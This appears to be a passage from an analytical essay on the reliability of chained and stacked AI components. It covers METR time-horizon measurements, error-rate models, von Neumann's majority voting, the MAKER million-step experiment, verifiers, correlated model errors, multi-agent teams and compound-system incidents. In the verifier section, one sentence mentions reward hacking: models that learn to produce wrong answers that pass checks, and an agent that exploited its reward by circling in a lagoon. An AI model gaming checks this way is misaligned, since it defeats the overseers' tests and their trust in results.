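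Sinha and colleagues reply that the puzzles measured the ability to carry out a plan, not the ability to find one. The models had followed the correct procedure for many moves before they went wrong, so they evidently knew it. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the task. Under the simple law, a player who makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time solves 7 disks about 88% of the time, 10 disks 36% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time. A plot of success against the number of disks would misleadingly suggest a sudden collapse in ability, although the player's accuracy on each move stays the same.

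The Apple group found that giving the models an explicit algorithm did not prevent the collapse, which supports this reply. But it also found that the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, even though they had room for more. A small constant error rate would not cause that. The execution account probably explains much of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi, but it does not show that every failure on a long problem has the same cause.

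Poor execution still limits anyone who needs the finished result. But it gives less reason to expect a permanent ceiling than an inability to reason would, because lower error rates allow longer chains of steps, and an ordinary program can often carry out a known procedure exactly.

### Half-lives on real tasks

Fixing a bug in a large program doesn't have easily counted steps, as a running sum does. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its tasks are mainly problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. METR times contractors on most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. AI agents then attempt each task several times. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the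 agent will succeed half the time.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. The agent doesn't necessarily work that long, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human time is for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, so an employee who already knew the code might need much less.

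In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that a simple rule could explain METR's results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its success rate then follows the pⁿ law, with human minutes as the steps. The rate decays exponentially with the length of the task, like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

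If the rule holds, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, whatever the half-life. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to 0.32, given the noise.

People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than the rule predicts. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. Ord thought people might be better at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that averaging over people of different ability would by itself produce a slow decline, even if each person failed at a constant rate.

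### Why the 80% horizon can be so short

Later models fitted the constant-error-rate rule less well. In late 2025, METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.09. If the model had the same 50% horizon and a constant error rate, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, and it would have completed 27-minute tasks about 94% of the time rather than 80%.

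One possible reason is that the danger is greatest at the start. An agent that has understood the problem and chosen a workable approach may be less likely to fail in its third hour than in its first. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his support for the constant rate on these grounds. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which success after t minutes is

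$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

The constant λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 makes the 80% horizon 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which explains only part of the gap for Opus 4.5. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value and was puzzled that its estimate was much like those for the other models.

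A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the failure rate stayed constant during each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of the tasks and one hour on the rest. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 2.6 hours and its 80% horizon is about 38 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25.

METR's records are strong evidence of such a mixture. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If every attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time. So the time a task takes people only loosely predicts whether an agent can do it. Much of the shortfall at 80% may come from fairly short tasks that an agent nearly always fails, which would be a sign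 of uneven abilities rather than of errors building up over a chain of steps.

The curve itself is also partly responsible. METR models the success rate as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is then h × 4^(−1/β), so a shallow curve puts the two horizons far apart. In a note on its methods, METR (2026) explains that the formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When an agent fails a few of them anyway, the fitting program flattens the whole curve to accommodate the failures. That lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

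METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by changing its results to show success on every task under 15 minutes. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results had improved.

Until March 2026, METR's program also contained a mistake that made every curve slightly too shallow. Fixing it reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a revised 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and a revised 80% horizon of about 20 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.36, so the correction moved this model's ratio from below Ord's predicted 0.32 to above it.

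Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans also widens the gap. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. A rough correction for this noise lowers Opus 4.6's longer horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises its shorter one from 70 to 76 minutes, so the ratio between them rises from 0.10 to 0.17. METR warns against relying on the exact figures, but the direction of the change indicates that part of the gap comes from the measurement rather than the agent.

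*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of this kind, however precise, can show that the failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of tasks whose failure rates don't fall could always have produced the same curve. Repeated attempts provide more information. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at one-hour tasks is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, since both require two hours without a failure. The two one-hour successes are more likely than the two-hour success if the rate rises during a task, and less likely if it falls.

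Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data and found no evidence that the rate falls. For the five most capable models in the original suite, the results pointed to a rising rate, which would happen if errors caused more errors. In the newer suite, nine of the ten leading models gave the same result when Zhao included all the tasks, but none did when the analysis was limited to tasks that people had timed. The test assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. If the second assumption is false, the result may mean only that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

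The constant rate is therefore a useful but unproven rule of thumb, and it is most uncertain for tasks that need high reliability. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and the data do not clearly favour either curve. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

### The growth of METR's horizons

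The growth in time horizons is much clearer than their exact level. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023) at about 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon therefore grew roughly 200-fold in three years. If Ord's constant failure rate were right, the chance of failing in each minute of human work would have fallen from about 18% to 0.1%.

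METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and estimates of the doubling time for recent years range from about three months to a little over four. These rates hold even if the individual horizons are quite uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with uncertain human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate.

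However, some doublings are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. An agent therefore has to improve much less to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The finding is also evidence against a constant failure rate per human minute. At a constant rate, an agent with a one-hour half-life would succeed on 98% of 2-minute tasks but only 71% of 30-minute ones.

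In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. When an agent passes most of the longest tasks, there are few results from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take 8 hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is below the 16-hour limit but still depends heavily on which tasks are included. On private tasks alone, which make up about 85% of the suite, it is 7 hours 11 minutes.

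METR has since extended its tests in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

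Results from inside AI companies raise a similar doubt. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that 80% horizons on OpenAI's own research work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. The data cover only a few months at one company, but they agree with METR's earlier finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. Messy work rarely comes with an automatic check, so an agent is also less likely to notice a mistake before building on it.

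## Making reliable structures from unreliable parts

The pⁿ law implies that long chains of steps will almost certainly fail because it assumes that nothing repairs a mistake. Engineers usually repair mistakes through error correction, which uses redundancy or checks to make a whole more reliable than its parts. The theory of error correction is the main reply to the claim that irregular parts cannot support a tall stack. It dates from the 1950s, when computers ran on vacuum tubes that often failed.

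### Von Neumann's majority gates

In 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann gave lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics*, that asked whether anyone could build a dependable machine from gates that each give the wrong output with some small probability e. A memory made of one gate that feeds its output back to itself shows the difficulty. If e is 1%, the stored bit is right only about 57% of the time after 100 cycles, and this figure falls toward 50% as the cycles continue.

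His remedy was to build three copies of a machine, give them all the same inputs, and send their outputs to a majority gate, which outputs whatever at least two of its three inputs agree on. The majority gate also fails with probability e. Suppose that each copy is wrong with probability d, independently of the others. Then at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3d²(1 − d) + d³, or 3d² − 2d³. The final output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails, so the new error probability is

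$$d' = e + (1 - 2e)(3d^2 - 2d^3)$$

If gates fail 1% of the time and the copies fed into them are wrong 10% of the time, one majority gate lowers the error to 3.7%. Three such assemblies feeding another majority gate lower it to 1.4%, and a further round lowers it to 1.06%. The error then settles at about 1.03%, however many stages follow. At that level, the majority gates remove errors as fast as they arrive, much as a restoring logic gate removes deviations in voltage.

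This works only if the three inputs are meant to carry the same signal and their errors are independent. Otherwise, the best general upper bound von Neumann could give on the error was e + 3d, which rises at every stage. He thought it "a good deal more realistic" to expect failures in real machines to depend on one another, but he analysed the independent case because it was simpler.

### Why the limit is one in six

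With worse gates the same design fails. If e is 20%, the formula turns an error of 10% into 21.7%, then 27.2%, then 30.9%, and eventually 50%. The change comes at e = 1/6. To see why, consider a signal that is wrong almost half the time and so carries almost no information. A majority gate multiplies its distance from one half by

$$\tfrac{3}{2}(1 - 2e)$$

which is greater than 1 only if e is below 1/6. Below that value, majority gates strengthen a faint signal until its error settles at

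$$d = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{1 - 6e}{1 - 2e}}\right)$$

At or above it, every signal fades to a coin toss, however reliable it was to begin with.

In 1991, Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved that von Neumann's noise limit of 1/6 for three-input gates cannot be raised in formulas, which are circuits where each gate sends its output to only one place. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) credits them with this result and settles the corresponding question for two-input gates. Researchers conjecture that the two-input limit also holds for circuits of any shape.

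Majority gates with more inputs tolerate more noise. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) extends von Neumann's analysis to majority gates of any size. For five inputs, the limit is an error rate of about 23%. The paper also presents a proof by William Evans and Leonard Schulman that reliability requires extra depth, because a gate with error rate e passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2e)² of the information that reaches it. To compute a function of very many inputs reliably, a circuit of three-input gates therefore needs at least 4% more layers than one with perfect gates if its gates fail 1% of the time, and at least 68% more if they fail 10% of the time. Above an error rate of about 21%, no circuit of three-input gates can reliably compute such a function.

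In von Neumann's first design, a machine can't be more reliable than its last gate, and the number of copies triples with each stage, so a computation ten stages deep needs 3¹⁰, or 59,049, copies of its first stage. His second design, which he called multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires that all carry the same signal. If nearly all the wires in a bundle are on, the bundle counts as on. No single gate decides the final answer, so a large enough N can make the error arbitrarily small. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) explains that schemes of this type run many noisy copies in parallel and alternate between a stage that computes and a stage that takes majorities. They need a modest number of extra gates, according to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023).

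These proofs depend only on how often a gate fails and whether it fails together with others, not on its internal workings or how it was made. AI systems have an advantage over von Neumann's machines, because ordinary software can count the votes almost perfectly. With e close to zero, the formula becomes d' = 3d² − 2d³, so voting lowers the error whenever d is below one half.

### A million moves without an error

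Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin applied the idea to a language model in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They tested their system, MAKER, on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, and the test allowed no errors.

MAKER calls the model separately for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the new position, which the software puts into the next prompt. The model never sees a long record of its own moves, so it is unlikely to show the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed, where errors in the record led to more errors. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew.

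Short calls also keep the cost of voting down, because two answers that cover many moves agree only if they match on every move. In the group's cost model, with a step accuracy of 99%, asking for 100 moves per call multiplies the total cost by about 2.7, and asking for 1,000 multiplies it by about 23,000.

For each move, the software keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. Let p be the probability that a single vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first contains k more right votes than wrong ones and the second k more wrong than right, so the first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. The probability of choosing the right move is therefore

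$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With a step accuracy of 99%, this gives the following results for the whole puzzle:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 right moves | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

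Raising the required lead, k, from 3 to 4 adds a third to the cost and makes success nearly certain, where before failure was likely. A chain of a billion steps would need k = 6 for a 99.9% chance of success. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, whereas without voting the chance of success shrinks exponentially.

Before counting votes, MAKER also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks the model again. About one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, but the error rate rose to around one in ten for answers longer than about 700 tokens. In one long answer, the model misjudged which moves were legal and then repeated itself, suggesting that perhaps "the stacks are not as we think". The rejected answers were too rare to change the average error rate much, but discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first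 two votes were both wrong, which can make the vote choose a wrong answer.

Meyerson and colleagues first measured several models on a random sample of moves and estimated the cost of solving the full puzzle with each. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors per move and so needed fewer votes, but its higher price outweighed that saving. They estimated that choosing gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. With k = 3, the run took more than three million calls and got every move right.

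### What MAKER had to assume

The researchers included a standard procedure for the puzzle in each prompt, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn and make the only other legal move in between. They also decided that one move would count as one step. The experiment therefore shows that a model can carry out a known plan over a very large number of steps, not that it can find one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program solves the same puzzle with very little computation. They wanted to test whether errors must accumulate when a language model takes the steps, and in this case errors did not accumulate.

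The right answer also had to be the most likely one at every step, because voting amplifies whichever answer the model produces most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60%. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the right one wins only 23% of the time, and if it needs a ten-vote lead, less than 2%. Under the three-vote rule, one such step would cap the success rate of the million-step task at 23%, even if every other step were perfect.

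Move 10,241 came close to being such a step. It needed 18 votes, far more than any other move. One peg held a pile with disk 2 on top and disk 14 at the bottom. In several answers, the model treated disk 14 as the top disk and put disk 13 on the pile, which is illegal because disk 13 is larger than disk 2. These answers also disagreed about whether disk 13 belonged at the top or the bottom of the list, so the wrong votes were split. A few lines of code that checked for illegal moves would have rejected them all.

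In a smaller experiment, the group let the system choose its own steps. Some calls proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and others voted on the proposals, the parts and the way to join the results. Using gpt-4.1-mini throughout, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and reached the target of 95% on six-digit numbers. In Dziri's tests, GPT-4 alone had nearly always failed on four-digit numbers. But multiplication is easy to divide up, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems can be broken into such small pieces.

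Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. MAKER compared moves exactly, but two good essays or research plans will almost never match word for word. Another model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but it could also make mistakes.

### Checks that multiply the odds

A verifier is anything that tests an output for correctness, such as the legality check that MAKER did without. Its value is easiest to calculate in odds. An answer with a 55% chance of being right has odds of 55 to 45, or 1.22. Suppose that a verifier accepts a right answer with probability β and a wrong one with probability α. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a preprint on combining unreliable problem-solvers, gives the rule for an answer that passes:

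$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

If 55 of 100 answers are right, and a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, it will accept 44 right answers and 9 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right 83% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by four, from 1.22 to 4.89, because the verifier is four times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

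If several verifiers make independent mistakes, their likelihood ratios multiply. An answer that passes two such checks is 95% likely to be right, one that passes three is 98.7% likely, and one that passes five is 99.92% likely. The system has to replace every answer that fails a check, so finding one that passes all five would take five or six attempts on average, or a few dozen calls in total. Aksu estimates that majority voting would need about 1,400 samples to reach the same reliability.

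A verifier that accepts wrong answers as often as right ones has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't raise the share of accepted answers that are right. If 55 of 100 answers are right and the verifier accepts 80% of both kinds, it passes 44 right answers and 36 wrong ones, and 55% of the accepted answers are right, the same as before. Adding more such verifiers only discards more answers at random. The rule applies however rarely the model's answers are right, as long as some are. Voting between two answers needs voters that are right more than half the time, but a good enough verifier can pick out a correct answer that the model produces once in a hundred attempts.

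Checks matter most when tasks branch. Suppose a problem splits into three parts, each of those into three more, and so on. The smallest parts are solved correctly 55% of the time, and joining three correct answers works 90% of the time. Without checks, the chance of a correct result is 15% after one level of joining and 0.3% after two. Aksu calculates that seven independent checks on each part, with the same ratio of 4, would make the whole result right at least 99% of the time in a tree of 121 parts with four levels of joining. This applies von Neumann's lesson that errors should be corrected at each stage, before they reach the next one.

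The calculation assumes that each check adds new evidence. Seven verifiers that all look for the same warning sign provide little more evidence than one. The ratio can also fall if training rewards a model for passing the check, because the model may learn to produce wrong answers that pass. OpenAI's boat-racing agent exploited its reward in a similar way, scoring points by circling in a lagoon instead of finishing the race. Aksu proves that once these wrong answers pass as often as right ones, the check adds nothing, no matter how well it caught ordinary mistakes. Proof checkers resist this because they accept only valid proofs, however the model produced them.

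### When voters make the same mistake

Both voting and checking can fail because of correlated errors, which are mistakes that several components or repeated samples make together. If a model answers 87.5% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, the majority of 11 samples will be right 99.9% of the time. But the same average could come from a mix of 90% ordinary questions, which each sample gets right 95% of the time, and 10% traps, which each sample gets right only 20% of the time. The majority then gets nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every trap wrong, so it scores 90.1%. Adding more votes lowers the score very slightly, because it removes the few lucky successes on traps.

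A long chain is likely to fail even if traps are rare. If one move in 10,000 on the 20-disk puzzle had been such a trap, there would have been about 105, and MAKER would almost certainly have failed. Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sample moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. That is reassuring, but a sample of that size could easily have missed traps that rare. MAKER's success on the full puzzle is better evidence against them.

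Not all correlation is harmful to this degree. Aksu shows that with enough votes, the majority is wrong on exactly those questions where the shared cause pushes each voter's accuracy below one half. If traps had lowered accuracy to 60% instead of 20%, enough samples would have got them right too. In that case correlation only makes voting less efficient. A common formula for the loss, which *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies to competition mathematics, is

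$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

where N is the number of votes, ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters, and N_eff is the number of independent votes that would be equally informative. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3. The obvious remedy is to give each attempt a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, but this did not help in those tests.

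*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error that remains no matter how many models vote, assuming a hidden common factor with a bell-shaped distribution influences them all. If each model is right 80% of the time and the hidden influences on different models have a correlation of 0.3, the remaining error is about 6%. If the models were independent, the error would approach zero as more of them voted.

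### How often different models share an error

Language models often make the same mistakes, although using models from different companies ought to make their errors less alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

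When two models both got a question wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they had different makers and designs. This could limit how much a committee gains from better members. However, better models get fewer questions wrong, so two excellent models may share most of their mistakes and still fail together less often than two poor ones.

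Some of the agreement also comes from errors in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, in some cases because the official answer was mistaken.

Later measurements still find that models' errors overlap a great deal. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a good verifier might have picked out correct answers that the vote missed.

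Two other studies estimate how many independent votes such panels are worth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine models grading other models' answers were worth about 2.2 votes, and found that no way of weighting the judges could raise this to three. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models were worth about 1.6 votes.

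Choosing models that differ more may reduce shared mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the ordinary writing of 38 models by measuring how well each pair's texts compressed together, since texts that share patterns compress better. They then measured how often each pair made the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance. The score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, which is still above chance. Comparing the meanings of the texts did not predict shared mistakes in this way. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models improves a vote.

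Correlated errors weaken model verifiers as well. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any mistake that it would also have made. Suppose there are 1,000 answers, 550 right and 450 wrong, and verifiers accept 80% of the right ones. Half of the wrong answers are mistakes the verifiers share, so they accept 80% of those too, but only 20% of the rest. One check raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 55% to 66%. Further checks by models that share the same mistakes can't raise it above 71%, because they accept those mistakes as often as right answers.

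### What a component has to be

Designed parts can fail together too. Three computers that run the same faulty program will give the same wrong answer, and a majority gate will pass it on. Learned components may be more prone to this, because language models train on much of the same text and nobody has a specification that would reveal their common faults. But the remedy is a different kind of check, which doesn't have to involve regular parts.

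The fourth premise of the stacking argument therefore fails as a general rule. A tall stack can work with inexact components if they are right often enough at each step for voting or checking to improve on them, their mistakes are independent enough for extra votes or checks to add information, and someone can recognise a right answer or at least tell when two answers agree. Under those conditions, reliability requires extra calls at each step, but the number per step grows only slowly with the length of the chain. Errors can still build up as the premise describes when the conditions fail, as they may in open-ended work with no agreed steps and no dependable check.

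## Assembling many models, and using models to make exact parts

Voting and checking make a model's individual steps more reliable, but builders often want a system that can do more than a single model can. Some join several models into a team, as Rao proposed, which adds learned components to the system. Others have models write programs or proofs that become parts of the system, and a program can replace some of the learned components with ordinary software.

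### When a team of agents beats one

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone, and the software combines their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, a lead agent hands out the work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the other agents message each other directly.

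The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 configurations altogether. They matched the total number of tokens, so the members of a team had to share what a single agent could spend by itself. The average success rates were as follows:

| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralized) | 55% (independent) |
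| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralized) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralized) | 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralized) |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

On average, teams did almost exactly as well as single agents. They did much better at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read the regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each move depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe was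 instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the term in their model that measures this effect was no longer significant under their stricter tests. The term that remained significant indicates only that teams tend to do well on tasks that single agents also do well on. The 45% rule did match 15 of 16 cases from the two task sets on software and the command line, but each case had only 20 tasks.

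Coordination takes up a growing share of the budget as teams get larger. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task. For n agents, the researchers fitted

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

which gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They fitted this to a handful of averages, so the figures for large teams are rough. In direct tests with up to nine agents, teams built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found something similar for agents that build web applications. The number of tokens per agent was lowest at around eight agents and then rose, although this measures cost and not the quality of the result.

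In these results, stacking models brings diminishing returns, and beyond some size the returns are negative. But the limit depends on how the task divides and how many tokens a builder is willing to use. The budget in the main experiments averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, and the models date from 2025.

### How errors spread through a team

The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralized teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures would strongly support the fourth premise of the stacking argument if they meant that independent agents fail 17 times as often as one agent.

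The amplification figures are token-based estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They are hard to interpret because the paper counted no coordination failures among independent agents. The ratio of failed tasks is much smaller. Kim and colleagues put it at 1.1 to 1.3, and their average success rates imply 1.18 for independent agents and close to 1 for the other teams. The amplification figure also did not significantly predict performance once they accounted for other features of the teams.

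The order of the arrangements still makes sense. Nothing compared the independent agents' answers, so that arrangement lacked the majority gate that von Neumann's design depends on. Teams whose agents checked each other's work made about 23% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. But they also made mistakes that a single agent cannot make, such as misreading a message or doing another agent's job. The rate of these mistakes was 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules.

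Communication between agents can also spread mistakes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticized each other's forecasts and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and later ones turned weak evidence from earlier ones into a confident probability without checking it. These are only two cases, but they show how communication can produce the correlated errors that make voting useless.

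### Failures where the parts meet

The best-known catalogue of failures in existing systems is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri and colleagues. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that, for an early version, human experts studied five open-source frameworks on 150 tasks and identified 14 types of failure. These included ignoring an assigned role, repeating work and forgetting earlier results. The later version covers 1,642 records of agents at work in seven frameworks. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) explains that experts developed the categories and a language model then applied them to the full set.

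The failures fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Cemri's group tried clearer roles and better coordination, but these were not enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the group's conclusion that better base models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy", because badly organized agents can fail even if each one is capable. That may be right, but a catalogue of failures cannot show how often a better model would make each mistake.

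In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) looked at a wider class of systems, those that combine language models with search, tools and ordinary software. They collected 150 incidents, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymized company reports. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and either affect users or alert the on-call engineer.

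One company's system searched its documents by turning them into vectors and finding those closest to the vector for a user's question. A scheduled job rebuilt the document vectors with a newer model, but the system still used the older model for questions. Each model worked on its own, but they had been trained separately and represented the same text with different vectors, so the search returned irrelevant documents. A language model wrote fluent answers from these documents for nine days before a user complained.

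In about half of the incidents, wrong outputs passed every automatic health check. Engineers took 4.2 days on average to notice these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In about a third of the incidents, a failure in one component grew worse as it passed through others.

But many of the causes had little to do with learning. More than half of the incidents began with tools, coordination software or the conversion of data between programs. Common faults there included slow responses, changed data formats and endless retries. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed, so checking each part cannot replace checking the whole system.

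Standard engineering remedies also helped. Paul and Nandy built a six-component system and deliberately introduced faults. Strict data formats at each boundary removed 92% of the failures caused by mismatched data, and checks on output quality caught 73% of silent failures. Circuit breakers, which cut off a component that keeps failing, reduced the average spread of a fault from 3.8 components to 0.4. These results come from one test system and may not carry over to larger ones. The sample of incidents came from a few companies and a few popular frameworks. Because it contains only failures, it also can't be used to estimate how often compound systems fail, or whether they fail more often as they grow.

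### An irregular builder and an exact product

An irregular learned component can also make exact parts that are not learned. A language model that adds by combining a rough estimate with a separate last digit can still write a program that adds any two whole numbers by the ordinary rules of arithmetic. The program does not contain the model's pathways, and it gives the same correct answer every time it runs.

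Using a model to make exact parts works if a good verifier rejects the bad ones. The model's errors then affect how much work it takes to make a part, not how well the part works. MAKER had to call its model again for every move, whereas a program that has passed its checks needs no further model calls, and other programs can build on it.

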